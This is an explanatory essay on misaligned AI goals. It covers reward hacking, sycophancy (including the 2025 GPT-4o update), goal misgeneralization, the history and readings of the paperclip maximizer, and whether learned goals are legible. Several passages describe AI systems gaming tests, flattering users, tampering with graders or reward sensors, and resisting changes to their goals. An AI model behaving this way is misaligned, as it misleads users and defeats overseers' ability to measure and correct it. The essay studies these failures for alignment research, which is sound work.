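# Legible Proxies and Inscrutable Goals in Misaligned AI Systems

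## How a trained system can acquire a goal nobody wrote

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers want. Engineers build most current systems by machine learning, in which they choose a measure of good performance and run an algorithm that searches for a system that does well on it. Misalignment can arise because the measure may differ from what the engineers want, and because the finished system may pursue something other than the measure. Researchers dispute what the resulting goal would look like. It could be a legible stand-in for what the designers want, such as praise or test scores, which people would recognise at once. It could also be inscrutable, meaning that no short description in human concepts captures it. People have used the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, to illustrate both.

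### Training and the missing text

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, which number in the billions in a modern language model. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains that engineers specify an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm, rather than a person, sets the parameters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning does this for ChatGPT. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. This stage comes after the model has learned to predict text and to copy good answers.

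In its simplest textbook form the update reads:

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(answer | question)

Here θ is the network's parameters, π(answer | question) is the probability that the network gives that answer, ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability fastest, α is a small step size and r is the score. (In practice engineers subtract an average from r, so that below-average answers become less likely.) The score is a single multiplier and does not record why the answer did well. Two answers that score 0.9, one for being right and the other for being charming, get the same multiplier, and whatever computation in the network helped to produce each answer becomes a little stronger. The essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* compares the training signal to a chisel, which need not look like the statue it carves.

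Unlike a goal acquired in training, a hand-written utility function can be read directly. The function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and a program built around it picks the action with the highest expected number. Suppose a programmer writes "maximize the count of diamonds in the vault". That may be a terrible goal, and maximizing it may have results the programmer never imagined, but a colleague can read the line and object that it gives the program a reason to steal.

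A network's training objective is readable, and it is easy to mistake for the network's goal. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. They give the example of a bottle cap, whose designer chose its shape because it keeps water in, though the cap itself pursues nothing. The training objective similarly describes how training selected the network. What the network does in a new setting depends on its parameters, which are a very long list of numbers with no explanation of what they do.

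### Goals, and ways of getting the wrong one

We can say that a system has a goal when that description predicts what the system competently does across a range of situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) also uses the term this way. A system can have a goal in this sense without having a desire or an internal representation of the goal. It may have several goals, which it trades off against each other or pursues in different contexts, as *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes, or it may have only a collection of habits that no single goal unifies.

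A *final goal* is one that a system pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. A chess program that captures a queen in order to win has winning as its final goal. A *proxy goal* is a final goal that correlated with good scores in training but is not what the designers wanted. Kokotajlo recounts an experiment with a small network that learned to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the network went straight past it to the top-right corner. "Get the cheese" and "go to the corner, then get the cheese" had produced equally good behaviour in training, and so would a third goal that Kokotajlo adds, "get the cheese if it is in the top right, otherwise avoid it". Something about the network made the corner easier to learn. He concedes that predicting which goal a network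 will learn is still more art than science.

*Misspecified training* uses a reward or selection signal that differs from what the designers want. For example, a school may want its pupils to learn but reward a tutoring program for the minutes they spend on screen. If the program then learns to hold their attention with puzzles that teach nothing, the result is *outer misalignment*, a failure in which the training objective itself is wrong. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as when a coding model writes the expected test results into its program without solving the problem.

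*Inner misalignment* is a failure in which the trained system acquires a goal different from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The training objective is 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. An objective based on reaching something red would give the same scores in every training maze, so an agent that scores perfectly may have learned either goal. Mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would distinguish the two. The original definition covers only networks that search internally over possible plans or outputs, though later usage is looser.

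*Goal misgeneralization* is competent pursuit of the wrong goal in situations that differ from training. In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it, steering past obstacles and collecting negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of competence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world helps an incompetent system but may make a system with a wrong goal more effective at reaching it.

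These categories overlap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalize badly from that imperfect version. The essay on inner and outer alignment rejects the division as a plan for building safe systems because the division assumes that the training objective should also be the system's goal. The essay argues that an agent that cares about high evaluations of its diamond production does not care about diamonds. One can accept this argument and still use the two terms to identify where a mismatch arises. Neither term determines whether people could recognise the resulting goal. For example, an agent that seeks red things is a case of inner misalignment, but its goal is easy to describe.

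### An assistant trained on approval

Suppose a company wants an assistant that helps its users. It has no direct measure of help, so it shows users pairs of answers and records which one they approve of more. Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, and the company therefore trains a second network, a *reward model* or grader, to predict them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe this as the typical arrangement. The grader reads a question and an answer and outputs one number, usually fitted so that

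P(users prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that about 73% of comparisons should favour A. The assistant then trains against the grader.

A similar failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a model in ChatGPT. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI tentatively believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user feedback probably made the problem worse.

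Now let the imagined assistant finish its training with excellent scores, and let a user show it a business plan that has a fatal flaw, plainly hoping for praise. At least four final goals fit the training record, and they part ways here:

- Helping users. The assistant points out the flaw, at some cost in goodwill.
- Being approved of. The assistant praises the plan, because this user will rate praise well.
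- Getting a high number from the grader. The assistant writes whatever scores highest, which may be an answer that no person would like, and if it could tamper with the grader it would have a reason to.
- Producing a bundle of text features that happened to go with approval. The assistant writes an answer of a certain length and warmth, with a list, a reassuring turn near the end and a hundred slighter regularities, whether or not anyone will read or score it.

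On an ordinary question, the four goals lead to much the same answer. When someone asks how to clear a blocked drain, a clear, correct answer helps them, pleases them, scores well and has the usual features of a good answer. Shah and colleagues point out more generally that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data and still behave differently on other inputs, and that which setting training produces depends on the network's inductive biases and on accidents such as its random starting values.

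A system can also learn an unintended goal that fits its training imperfectly. In a small grid game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught it. Shields protected it but earned no points. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often outlived the monsters but kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. It had earned points for apples in training and never for shields, so its training did include evidence that distinguished the two goals, but too little to prevent the mistake. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake.

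For the approval-trained assistant, the remaining evidence may even point to the wrong goal. When users give an unwelcome truth a low rating, an assistant that aims to help scores lower than one that aims for approval. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motivations training favours, concludes more generally that if the reward is flawed, the intended motivation does not earn the highest possible score. This makes the intended motivation less likely but does not rule it out. According to the essay, pursuing the reward itself can earn the maximum score, and so can a combination of proxies with the right weights.

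Knowing that an assistant's goal is helping, approval or the grader's number helps predict its behavior. Someone who learned that the assistant sought approval could guess how it would treat a grieving user, or a panel of judges with known tastes. Predictions are harder to make from the grader's number than they seem, because the short phrase refers to something odd. Christian and colleagues used ten publicly available graders to score every token (a word or a fragment of one) in each grader's vocabulary as a reply to a request to name, in one word, the greatest thing ever. Some graders scored about 128,000 candidates and others 256,000. The rankings differed starkly, even between graders from the same developer, and the graders overvalued common tokens. Two assistants that both seek a high number, but from different graders, could therefore aim to produce quite different text.

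The bundle of features may have no name, though some of its likely ingredients do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They collected human verdicts on 100 pairs for each feature and compared them with the choices of graders and of language models acting as judges. The graders and judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the features had a slight negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12) and a clear positive one with a strong grader's preferences (+0.36). This may come partly from the graders' training data, in which annotators had picked the answer structured as a list 65.5% of the time when the other was not. But the researchers chose the five features in advance, so the study could only detect features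 that already had names.

A method that does not start from such a list gives some reason to expect short descriptions. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applied sparse autoencoders, which split a numerical summary of a text into separate features, to six sets of human ratings. It found that five to ten concepts expressible in plain language account for much of the preference signal. A later version, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, covers seven sets and again traces most of what they measure to a small number of interpretable features. But this is evidence about the ratings, and a network trained on them could learn from the part of the signal those concepts don't explain, or learn regularities that merely accompany the concepts, since the update rule does not favour a pattern for being easy to name.

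In one published case, the accidental feature had a name. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT‑5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward favoured answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. The habit also spread to conversations in which nobody had selected the personality. A verbal tic is far from a final goal, and this one can be explained without supposing that the models wanted goblins. The investigation was possible because people had noticed a word, and engineers could then sort outputs by whether they contained it. They could not have searched this way for a preference spread thinly over a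 thousand small features of style.

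## The paperclip maximizer: three readings and the documents

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI, far more capable than people, whose final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Writers tell it in at least three ways, which differ in how the AI got this goal. In two of them, the goal is as easy to recognise as a wish for approval. In the third, the goal may have no short description, and "paperclip" is only an observer's name for what the AI ends up making.

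The AI's next steps are much the same in every telling. In LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an old version of a reference entry on a discussion site about reasoning and AI, the AI might begin by collecting paperclips, earning money to buy them or manufacturing them. It would also work on becoming more intelligent so that it could find better ways to make paperclips. It would not change its goal, because a future self that wanted something else would make fewer. People die as a side effect when the AI uses up resources they need to survive. The entry's editors add that the AI might not have to improve itself much, because in a society that AI systems already largely run, some narrow trick could be enough to take over the rest.

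A common objection is that nothing so intelligent would do something so pointless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first to write about the dangers of advanced AI, answers it in MIRI's podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He imagines a being from another dimension that offers our civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would work out how to make a great many, and they would keep growing food and doing science because they could not keep up production otherwise. An AI whose end goal was paperclips could make the same plans from the same facts. It would only have to work out which course of action leads to the most paperclips and take it.

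The general claim is called the *orthogonality thesis*. In Yudkowsky's wording, an arbitrarily powerful intelligence can pursue any tractable goal without being defective as an intelligence. He allows that some minds, including human ones, change their values as they get smarter, and claims only that a paperclip maximizer doesn't have to. The thesis is therefore about which minds are possible. The three versions of the story differ on which goals training is likely to produce, a question the thesis doesn't cover.

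### Where the goal comes from

In the *popular version*, a factory owner puts an AI in charge of making paperclips, or a paperclip company happens to be the first to discover how to build general AI, and the AI carries out its instructions without limit. The AI has the goal that people gave it, but they failed to think about what that goal would lead to.

In *Bostrom's version*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003, well-meaning programmers make a mistake when they design an AI's goal system. As a result, the AI's top goal is to manufacture paperclips, even though nobody asked for them.

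In the *molecular version*, which Yudkowsky says is the one he meant, the developers lose control of the AI's utility function. The resulting function looks random to people, and the most efficient way to satisfy it is to make tiny molecules that happen to be shaped like paperclips. Yudkowsky later called such things *squiggles*, meaning small physical patterns that an AI might value but that are worthless and meaningless to people.

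Why would the paperclips be so small? In December 2018 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he had in mind a function whose "maximum utility per gram" lies in tiny molecular structures. Suppose that the AI's utility function adds up the value of every object of some kind, and that one more object is always worth as much as the last. If each object has value v and mass m, and the AI controls a total mass M, then the most it can get from objects of that kind is

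total value = M × (v / m)

Once the AI has taken everything within reach, it cannot increase M much, so it looks for the kind of object with the highest v/m. If a one-gram desk paperclip and a molecule of 10⁻²¹ grams each count as 1, a kilogram of matter is worth 1,000 as desk paperclips and 10²⁴ as molecules. The *optimum* of a goal, the state of the world that best satisfies it, can therefore look nothing like the objects people would give as examples. The calculation assumes that value keeps adding up, so an AI whose goal was fully met by ten paperclips would have no reason to shrink them.

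By the same arithmetic, if the programmers in Bostrom's version had defined a paperclip by its shape alone, their AI would do best by making paperclip-shaped molecules. The paperclips could therefore be equally small in both stories. The stories differ in whether a person put paperclips into the goal, even by accident, or the shape emerged from a function that nobody chose.

### The texts of 2003 and 2004

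The earliest known dated mention of the paperclip idea is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, a mailing list about future technology. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if he thought the hostile AIs he was discussing would have "any of those qualities" beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". The sentence doesn't mention molecules or explain how an AI would acquire this goal. He didn't present the idea as new or attribute it to anyone else.

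The wording does fit part of what he remembered later. In the 2018 podcast, he said he first used the example to answer someone who felt we should not stand in the way of things smarter than us, because whatever they created would be worthwhile. The phrase "those qualities" suggests that in March 2003 he was answering someone who had credited future AIs with admirable traits. In that context, the paperclips serve as an example of something worthless, and it hardly matters how the AI came to want them.

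The same year, Bostrom (2003) used paperclips as an example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The first is in a list of ways a superintelligence would differ from other technologies, under the heading that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and that it would resist any attempt to alter this goal. Like Yudkowsky's message, this passage leaves out where the goal came from.

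Three sections later, Bostrom explains how a paperclip maximizer could arise, as he discusses how developers might fail to give a superintelligence philanthropic values. They might deliberately build it to serve only a small group, or well-meaning programmers might make a serious error in designing its goal system. Such an error could produce a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips, and which turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. A more subtle outcome, he writes, would be a false utopia that we might now judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing are permanently lost. He warns that "we need to be careful about what we wish for", since we might get it.

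That warning sounds like the popular version and may have encouraged it, but Bostrom's programmers do not wish for paperclips. He does not specify their mistake, and a "goal system" might include the machinery that stores, interprets or protects a goal as well as the goal itself. It seems fair to read the passage as a failure of specification, because Bostrom assumes throughout that designers specify the AI's original motivations. He even recommends building a superintelligence with an explicit, declared top goal, because such a system can be relied on to keep that goal. If your top goal is X, and becoming someone who wants Y would make X less likely, you have no reason to become that person. Bostrom uses this argument to show that a friendly AI would stay friendly, but it equally implies that a paperclip maximizer would remain one. He limits the argument to systems with a clearly identified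 top goal, and notes that humans may not have one. A trained neural network may not have one either.

The next text is from SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded. On 15 February 2004, he was arguing with Keith Henson over whether copies of an AI, separated by millions of light years, would come into conflict. Yudkowsky held that copies of an AI that turned everything into paperclips would not, because they would all still want the same thing however much each one learned. Henson doubted that the goal would stay fixed. He suggested that if the AI thought about what paperclips are used for, it might switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, which do a better job, and then give up holding paper together and make magnetic storage instead.

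Henson treated paperclips as a way to keep papers together, which a sensible agent would drop once it found a better one. Yudkowsky (2004) replied in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*: "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" For the AI in the example, paperclips are the final goal, so learning what people use them for gives it no reason to prefer report covers.

The exchange is also evidence about what Yudkowsky meant by a paperclip at the time. Henson clearly had the office kind in mind, and Yudkowsky did not correct him. He added that if you want something besides paperclips, "you should not build a paperclip optimization process". This remark fits an AI whose builders chose its goal better than it fits one whose builders lost control of it. He also supposed that Henson was thinking of something like reinforcement on neural networks, which does not cleanly separate a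 system's beliefs from its values, whereas his own example assumed that they were separate. This does not rule out that he had a molecular version in mind. The argument was about whether an AI's goal would stay the same across great distances, so he had no need to explain how the AI first got that goal.

### What Yudkowsky said later

Fifteen years after the Extropians message, Sam Harris asked on his podcast whether the thought experiment came from Bostrom. Yudkowsky replied, "As far as I know, it's me," but added that it could still be Bostrom. He said someone had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began, and that if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips".

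He then described the original scenario as one in which an AI ends up with "a randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happens to be "a particular kind ...". As people passed the story on, he said, it became one about an AI in charge of a paperclip factory. He objected to this version partly because the first general AI will come from a laboratory that is trying to build one, just as the first airplane did not assemble itself in a junk heap. He also thought that the laboratory's staff would not be foolish enough to tell their AI to make paperclips, make money or end all war. He was worried about the technical difficulty of getting an AI to have a particular set of goals, keep them and carry them out in the real world. An AI whose developers fail at this does something random, and paperclips stand for anything that would look worthless even to a person with very broad sympathies.

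His Twitter post that December repeated the description and added the phrase about utility per gram. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the original message, which he thought he had sent to Extropians or SL4. He described it as the one "wherein I first talked about losing control of an AI's utility function", in which tiny molecules shaped like paperclips were the most efficient way to fulfill that function. So he did not regard the March 2003 message, or at least the sentence people quote from it, as the one he remembered. No message matching his description has been found.

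LessWrong's editors meanwhile rewrote their entry, which had credited the idea to Bostrom's paper and described ordinary paperclips. They renamed it "Squiggle Maximizer", replaced the paperclips in the opening lines with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles", and credited conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003. They later changed the credit to a first mention by Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. According to a historical note they added, many people took the story to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips, and so about outer misalignment. The intended lesson, according to the note, was inner misalignment, in which humans gave the AI some other goal and its internal processes converged on one that looks completely arbitrary to us. The edit history shows that the note first presented this intention as fact. An editor then changed it to report that Yudkowsky "has since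 stated" this, which is all the evidence supports.

LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, last edited on 5 April 2023, was only partly rewritten. It opens with the molecular version, but most of the rest is closer to Bostrom's. It still has his line about factories spreading into space, and its AI still has "one simple goal", to maximize the number of paperclips. It also keeps a list of similar thought experiments, in which AIs set out to eliminate cancer, solve the Riemann Hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics) or increase the number of smiles. Each goal can be stated in a few words, and the Riemann example needs no inner misalignment, because an AI seeking a proof might convert all available matter into computer processors while pursuing exactly the goal its designers chose.

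### Did people misread Yudkowsky?

The claim that they did combines the questions of who thought of the example, what he meant, and whom his readers misunderstood.

Yudkowsky wrote the earliest dated text, but he may not have had the idea first. Bostrom's paper gives only the year 2003, and since authors usually submit conference papers months before publication, he may have written his two passages before or after 11 March. The two men knew each other's work, and Bostrom cites Yudkowsky for an experiment on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement and on friendliness as a top goal, but he doesn't credit anyone for the paperclips.

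One could argue from the texts that Bostrom came up with the example first. He explains it, while Yudkowsky mentions it in passing, as if readers already knew it, so Yudkowsky may have seen a draft. But Yudkowsky might also have mentioned it casually because he had explained it in an earlier message that is now lost, or because he had just picked a silly object and thought it needed no explanation. The two may also have discussed the example in private, in which case the archives would not show who started it.

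The fact that nobody has found an earlier message doesn't prove much either. An AI model that searched the archives reported no mention of paperclips before March 2003, but it also dated the first discussion on SL4 to June 2004, four months after Yudkowsky's exchange with Henson. Since the search missed that exchange, it could have missed earlier messages too.

The claim that Yudkowsky originally meant the molecular version of the paperclip story rests on statements he made from 2018 onwards. No paperclip text from 2003 containing that version has turned up, and his 2004 reply to Henson fits ordinary paperclips at least as well. People's memories of what they meant fifteen years earlier tend to drift towards their later views, and by 2018 he had spent many years writing about how hard it is to give an AI any particular goal.

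Some indirect evidence supports Yudkowsky. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Yudkowsky, 2003), sent in May 2003, he told the computer scientist Bill Hibbard that it was dangerous to believe that AIs just do what they're told. So two months after the Extropians message, he was already worried about AIs whose goals differ from their instructions. He was using the molecules in his arguments by June 2006 at the latest, when Hibbard disputed with him over tiny molecular smiley faces in *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006). He plausibly had something like the molecular version in mind in 2003, and he may well have written it down. But readers who had only the surviving texts could not have found it there, so it seems unfair to say that they misread him.

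Many of these readers learned the example from Bostrom rather than Yudkowsky. Bostrom's paper was public and explained the example more fully than Yudkowsky's message did, and Bostrom did intend it to show a mistake in design. He told the story again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay from the digital art organisation Rhizome, traces the online paperclip game to the thought experiment in that book. Readers who learned from Bostrom that careful people could specify a goal wrongly had understood him correctly.

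The popular version misreads both Bostrom and Yudkowsky by turning a design mistake into a request. LessWrong's historical note obscures this by equating the belief that the AI was instructed to make paperclips with outer misalignment. Bostrom's programmers gave no such instruction, but their failure still counts as outer misalignment if they specified the wrong goal.

The note's vocabulary is also newer than the texts it describes. Hubinger and colleagues defined inner alignment in a 2019 paper. In the 2018 podcast, Yudkowsky described a wider worry, the difficulty of getting an AI to have, keep and carry out a set of goals. An AI that started with the right goal and lost it while rewriting itself would fit his description but not the 2019 definition, which is about what training produces.

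Some critics of the renaming set aside the question of priority and argue that the paperclip maximizer and the squiggle maximizer are distinct ideas with different lessons, and that the history of one is no reason to stop using the other. They think relabeling the old entry was a mistake because people had used the paperclip maximizer in its familiar sense for years, whatever its author first intended. This seems right. If someone found a message from 2002 that mentioned the molecules, Yudkowsky would have a much better claim to priority, but Bostrom's point about well-meaning programmers would be just as true.

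### What each version teaches

The three readings differ in what would have prevented the disaster. In the popular version, the factory owner could have asked for 10,000 paperclips or told the AI to stop when the warehouse was full. This version warns about literal obedience and goals without limits. It is also the easiest of the three to dismiss, since one can reply, as Yudkowsky himself does, that nobody competent would give such an order.

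That reply does not work against Bostrom's version, in which competent people intended something good. They could have prevented the disaster by finding their mistake, and the kind of system he recommends has a declared goal that they could inspect. But such mistakes can be hard to see even in a declared goal. His false utopia, for example, is a goal that its designers might read and approve, then later regret.

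In the molecular version, the AI would have acquired a different goal even if the developers had chosen a good objective and checked every word of it. Whether training tends to produce such goals is a separate question, and Richard Ngo has since argued that it might. If it does, better instructions and objectives are not enough, and developers also need a way to influence or inspect what the system has learned.

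The assistant that a company trains on its users' approval can fail in all three ways. In the popular version, the company tells the assistant to win as much approval as possible, and it flatters everyone. In Bostrom's version, the company wants the assistant to be helpful but mistakenly writes approval into its goal. In the molecular version, the assistant ends up pursuing a bundle of text features that happened to go with approval. With enough power and freedom, it might fill its servers with short strings of characters that have those features in the highest concentration, and no user would approve of them or even recognise them as answers.

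People who merge the versions tend to miss one of these lessons. If every paperclip story is about a foolish request, more careful wording seems to be the remedy, and it is hard to see why anyone would worry about an AI whose developers asked for the right thing. Readers who take all the stories to be about squiggles overlook ordinary specification errors, which engineers already make. OpenAI probably made one when it added users' thumbs-up clicks to ChatGPT's reward.

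A merged story also makes it harder to think about detection, because the word "paperclip" suggests a goal that people could recognise if they managed to look inside the AI. In Bostrom's version, an investigator who suspected that the AI wanted paperclips could search for that concept among its goals and predict that it would prefer a wire factory to a bakery. In the molecular version, the AI's goals might not include the concept of a paperclip, and nobody would notice the resemblance until the AI had started making the molecules.

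## What it means for a goal to be legible or inscrutable

A goal is legible to the extent that a short description in human concepts lets people predict which outcomes the system would choose. It is inscrutable to the extent that no such description exists, even for someone who knows everything about the system. A legible goal can still be strange, harmful or well hidden.

### The length of the shortest description

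A formula makes the parts of this idea explicit. It is only an illustration, not an established measure:

L(a, S) = length of the shortest description, in human concepts, from which a person could correctly predict at least a share a of the system's choices in the situations S

The choices to predict here are between outcomes, such as an honest answer and a flattering one, rather than between individual moves. Winning accurately describes a strong chess program's goal, but a weaker player who knows this still can't predict its next move.

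The formula requires human concepts because a printout of a network's code and parameters would predict every choice the network makes, but no person could use it. Human concepts also make some descriptions much shorter. "It wants approval" takes only three words because readers already know a great deal about what people approve of, which would otherwise have to be spelled out.

Requiring more accuracy never shortens the description of a goal, and changing the situations it covers can make it much longer. Suppose the assistant that a company trains on its users' approval ends up pursuing the bundle of text features. To use invented numbers, "it gives the answer users would like best" might predict 97% of its choices between drafts on ordinary customer questions. When the company then has it fill web pages that nobody will rate, the same description predicts only 55% of its choices, barely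 better than chance. Adding that it likes lists, a warm tone and a reassuring turn near the end could raise that to 65%. If reaching 90% took forty thousand more words, the goal would have an eight-word description on ordinary questions and one as long as a short novel on the unrated pages. Investigators who tested the assistant only on questions like those in training would find the eight-word description and might not look further.

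Training examples cannot rule out that a system has learned a different concept from the intended one. In the 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky counts the concepts an image classifier might learn. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A concept can include or exclude each image, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Any realistic set of labelled examples leaves a vast number of concepts that fit every label.

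Nearly all of these concepts are inscrutable, because there are far more concepts than short descriptions. A page of text holds roughly 24,000 bits, so texts of a page or less can pick out fewer than 2²⁴⁰⁰¹ concepts. As Yudkowsky says, the concept a system learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the way its learning procedure favours some concepts over others that fit the data equally well. The count therefore doesn't show that training tends to find inscrutable concepts. A strong bias towards simple concepts would exclude almost all of the possible concepts, although what is simple for a network need not be simple for a person.

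The length of a description also depends on which words people have. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes new words for concepts that machines have and people lack. It also distinguishes understanding a concept from being able to refer to it. "Doomscroll" is useful because people who have learned it can apply it to cases they haven't seen before. If we named the assistant's bundle of features "blick", the definition of "blick" would still count towards the length of the description until people could apply the word to new cases. A goal that is inscrutable today could become legible if people learned the concept.

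Sometimes a word conveys an instruction to a model that people would not see in it. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes an experiment with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model. The researchers added a new word and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, until requests using the word produced single-sentence answers. They then asked the model for synonyms. It listed "absence" and "no", which seemed odd but possible, and "lack", which seemed less related. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), which summarises the result, reports that asking for "a lack answer" made the responses substantially shorter.

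The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. "Lack" is a very compact description of the behaviour for Gemma, but a person told that a model likes to give "lack answers" would learn nothing. The researchers could also describe the behaviour plainly, because they had chosen it themselves. Nobody starts out with a plain description of a goal that emerges from training by accident, because nobody chose it.

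### Four things "alien" can mean

People who call an AI's goal alien, random or arbitrary may be making any of four claims. They may mean that it is hard to describe, in the sense above. They may mean that it is hard to discover, because the system conceals it or because nobody thinks to look for it. They may mean that it is impossible to trace to the training signal, so that nobody could explain even in hindsight why this training produced it. Or they may mean that it is worthless to people, so that a world that satisfied it perfectly would contain nothing anyone cares about. The answers differ from one goal to the next:

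| Goal | Hard to describe? | Hard to discover? | Impossible to trace to training? | Worthless to people at its optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office paperclips | No | Only if the AI conceals it | Depends on the training | Yes |
| A molecular squiggle | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, as Yudkowsky tells the story | Yes |
| High reward | No | Yes, during training | No | Yes |
| Matter arranged for maximum pleasure | Partly | Only if the AI conceals it | Depends on the training | Disputed |
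| The unnamed bundle of text features | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Whether a goal can be traced to its origin depends on its history as well as its content. If a factory rewarded its AI for each paperclip produced, a goal of making paperclips would be easy to explain. The same goal would be baffling in a customer-service assistant, though just as easy to describe.

The goal of making molecular squiggles may be easier to describe than it sounds. A chemist can write down the structure of a simple molecule in one line, and adding "as many of these as possible" completes the description. Under LessWrong's definition, people would consider squiggles almost worthless, but they might still be able to describe them. The underlying utility function could still be very long, because a complicated function can have a simple optimum. In that case, the short description would predict what the AI does once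 it can make the molecules, but might predict very little before then.

High reward is a traceable goal because it is the training signal. But it is hard to discover during training, when a system that pursues reward and one that pursues what the reward measures may behave identically. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) works out what a reward-seeking agent would do if it could distort its own evidence. The agent observes a reward of d(r), where r is what an undistorted sensor would show and d is a distortion that the agent controls. If rewards go up to 1, the agent best achieves this easily stated goal by choosing the distortion that outputs 1 whatever r is.

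Matter arranged for maximum pleasure, or *hedonium*, also has a short name. Knowing the name lets us predict an AI's choices only roughly, because people disagree about what pleasure is and what would produce the most of it. They also disagree about whether hedonium is worthless, and no fact about the AI would settle that. A classical utilitarian who thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself would regard a universe of hedonium as the best one possible. Yudkowsky thinks a future spent replaying one optimised experience would have lost its value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, says some of his friends endorse values of the kind Yudkowsky rejects.

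The bundle of text features is the only clear case of an inscrutable goal in the table, yet it came from the training signal in an ordinary way, because each feature happened to go with approval. An engineer with a complete record of training could in principle show how each feature grew stronger, though the explanation might be as long as the goal itself. The bundle produces answers that people find useful on ordinary questions, and it looks worthless only when it is maximized.

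In a 2024 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument depended on an AI building things that would have no value even to someone with a very broad and cosmopolitan view of what is valuable. It was unimportant whether those things were small, simple squiggles. The AI might build giant mechanical clocks instead, and squiggles of nickel as big as a solar system would be no better. He still thought small size an obvious guess, since people don't make paperclips as large as skyscrapers either, but nothing else in his argument relied on it. He also said he wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than human ones.

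Evidence that training produces legible goals would not by itself show that those goals are worthwhile, since "as many paperclips as possible" is perfectly legible. It would bear on whether people could notice the goal in time to act. An inscrutable goal is also not necessarily worthless. A civilization on another planet might have aims that no human could summarise, and a broad-minded person could still be glad that it existed.

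### The dispute over smiles

A short description can also mislead the people who write it, because they unknowingly fill in what it leaves out. Yudkowsky uses the term "magical categories" for simple words that seem to cover everything one wants an AI to do. His main example comes from a proposal by Hibbard.

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as a way to make AI safe, because rules are ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines the right emotions instead. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as the source of reward. Hibbard saw that a kind-sounding goal can have a terrible optimum, and warned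 that a machine built to maximise average happiness might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people.

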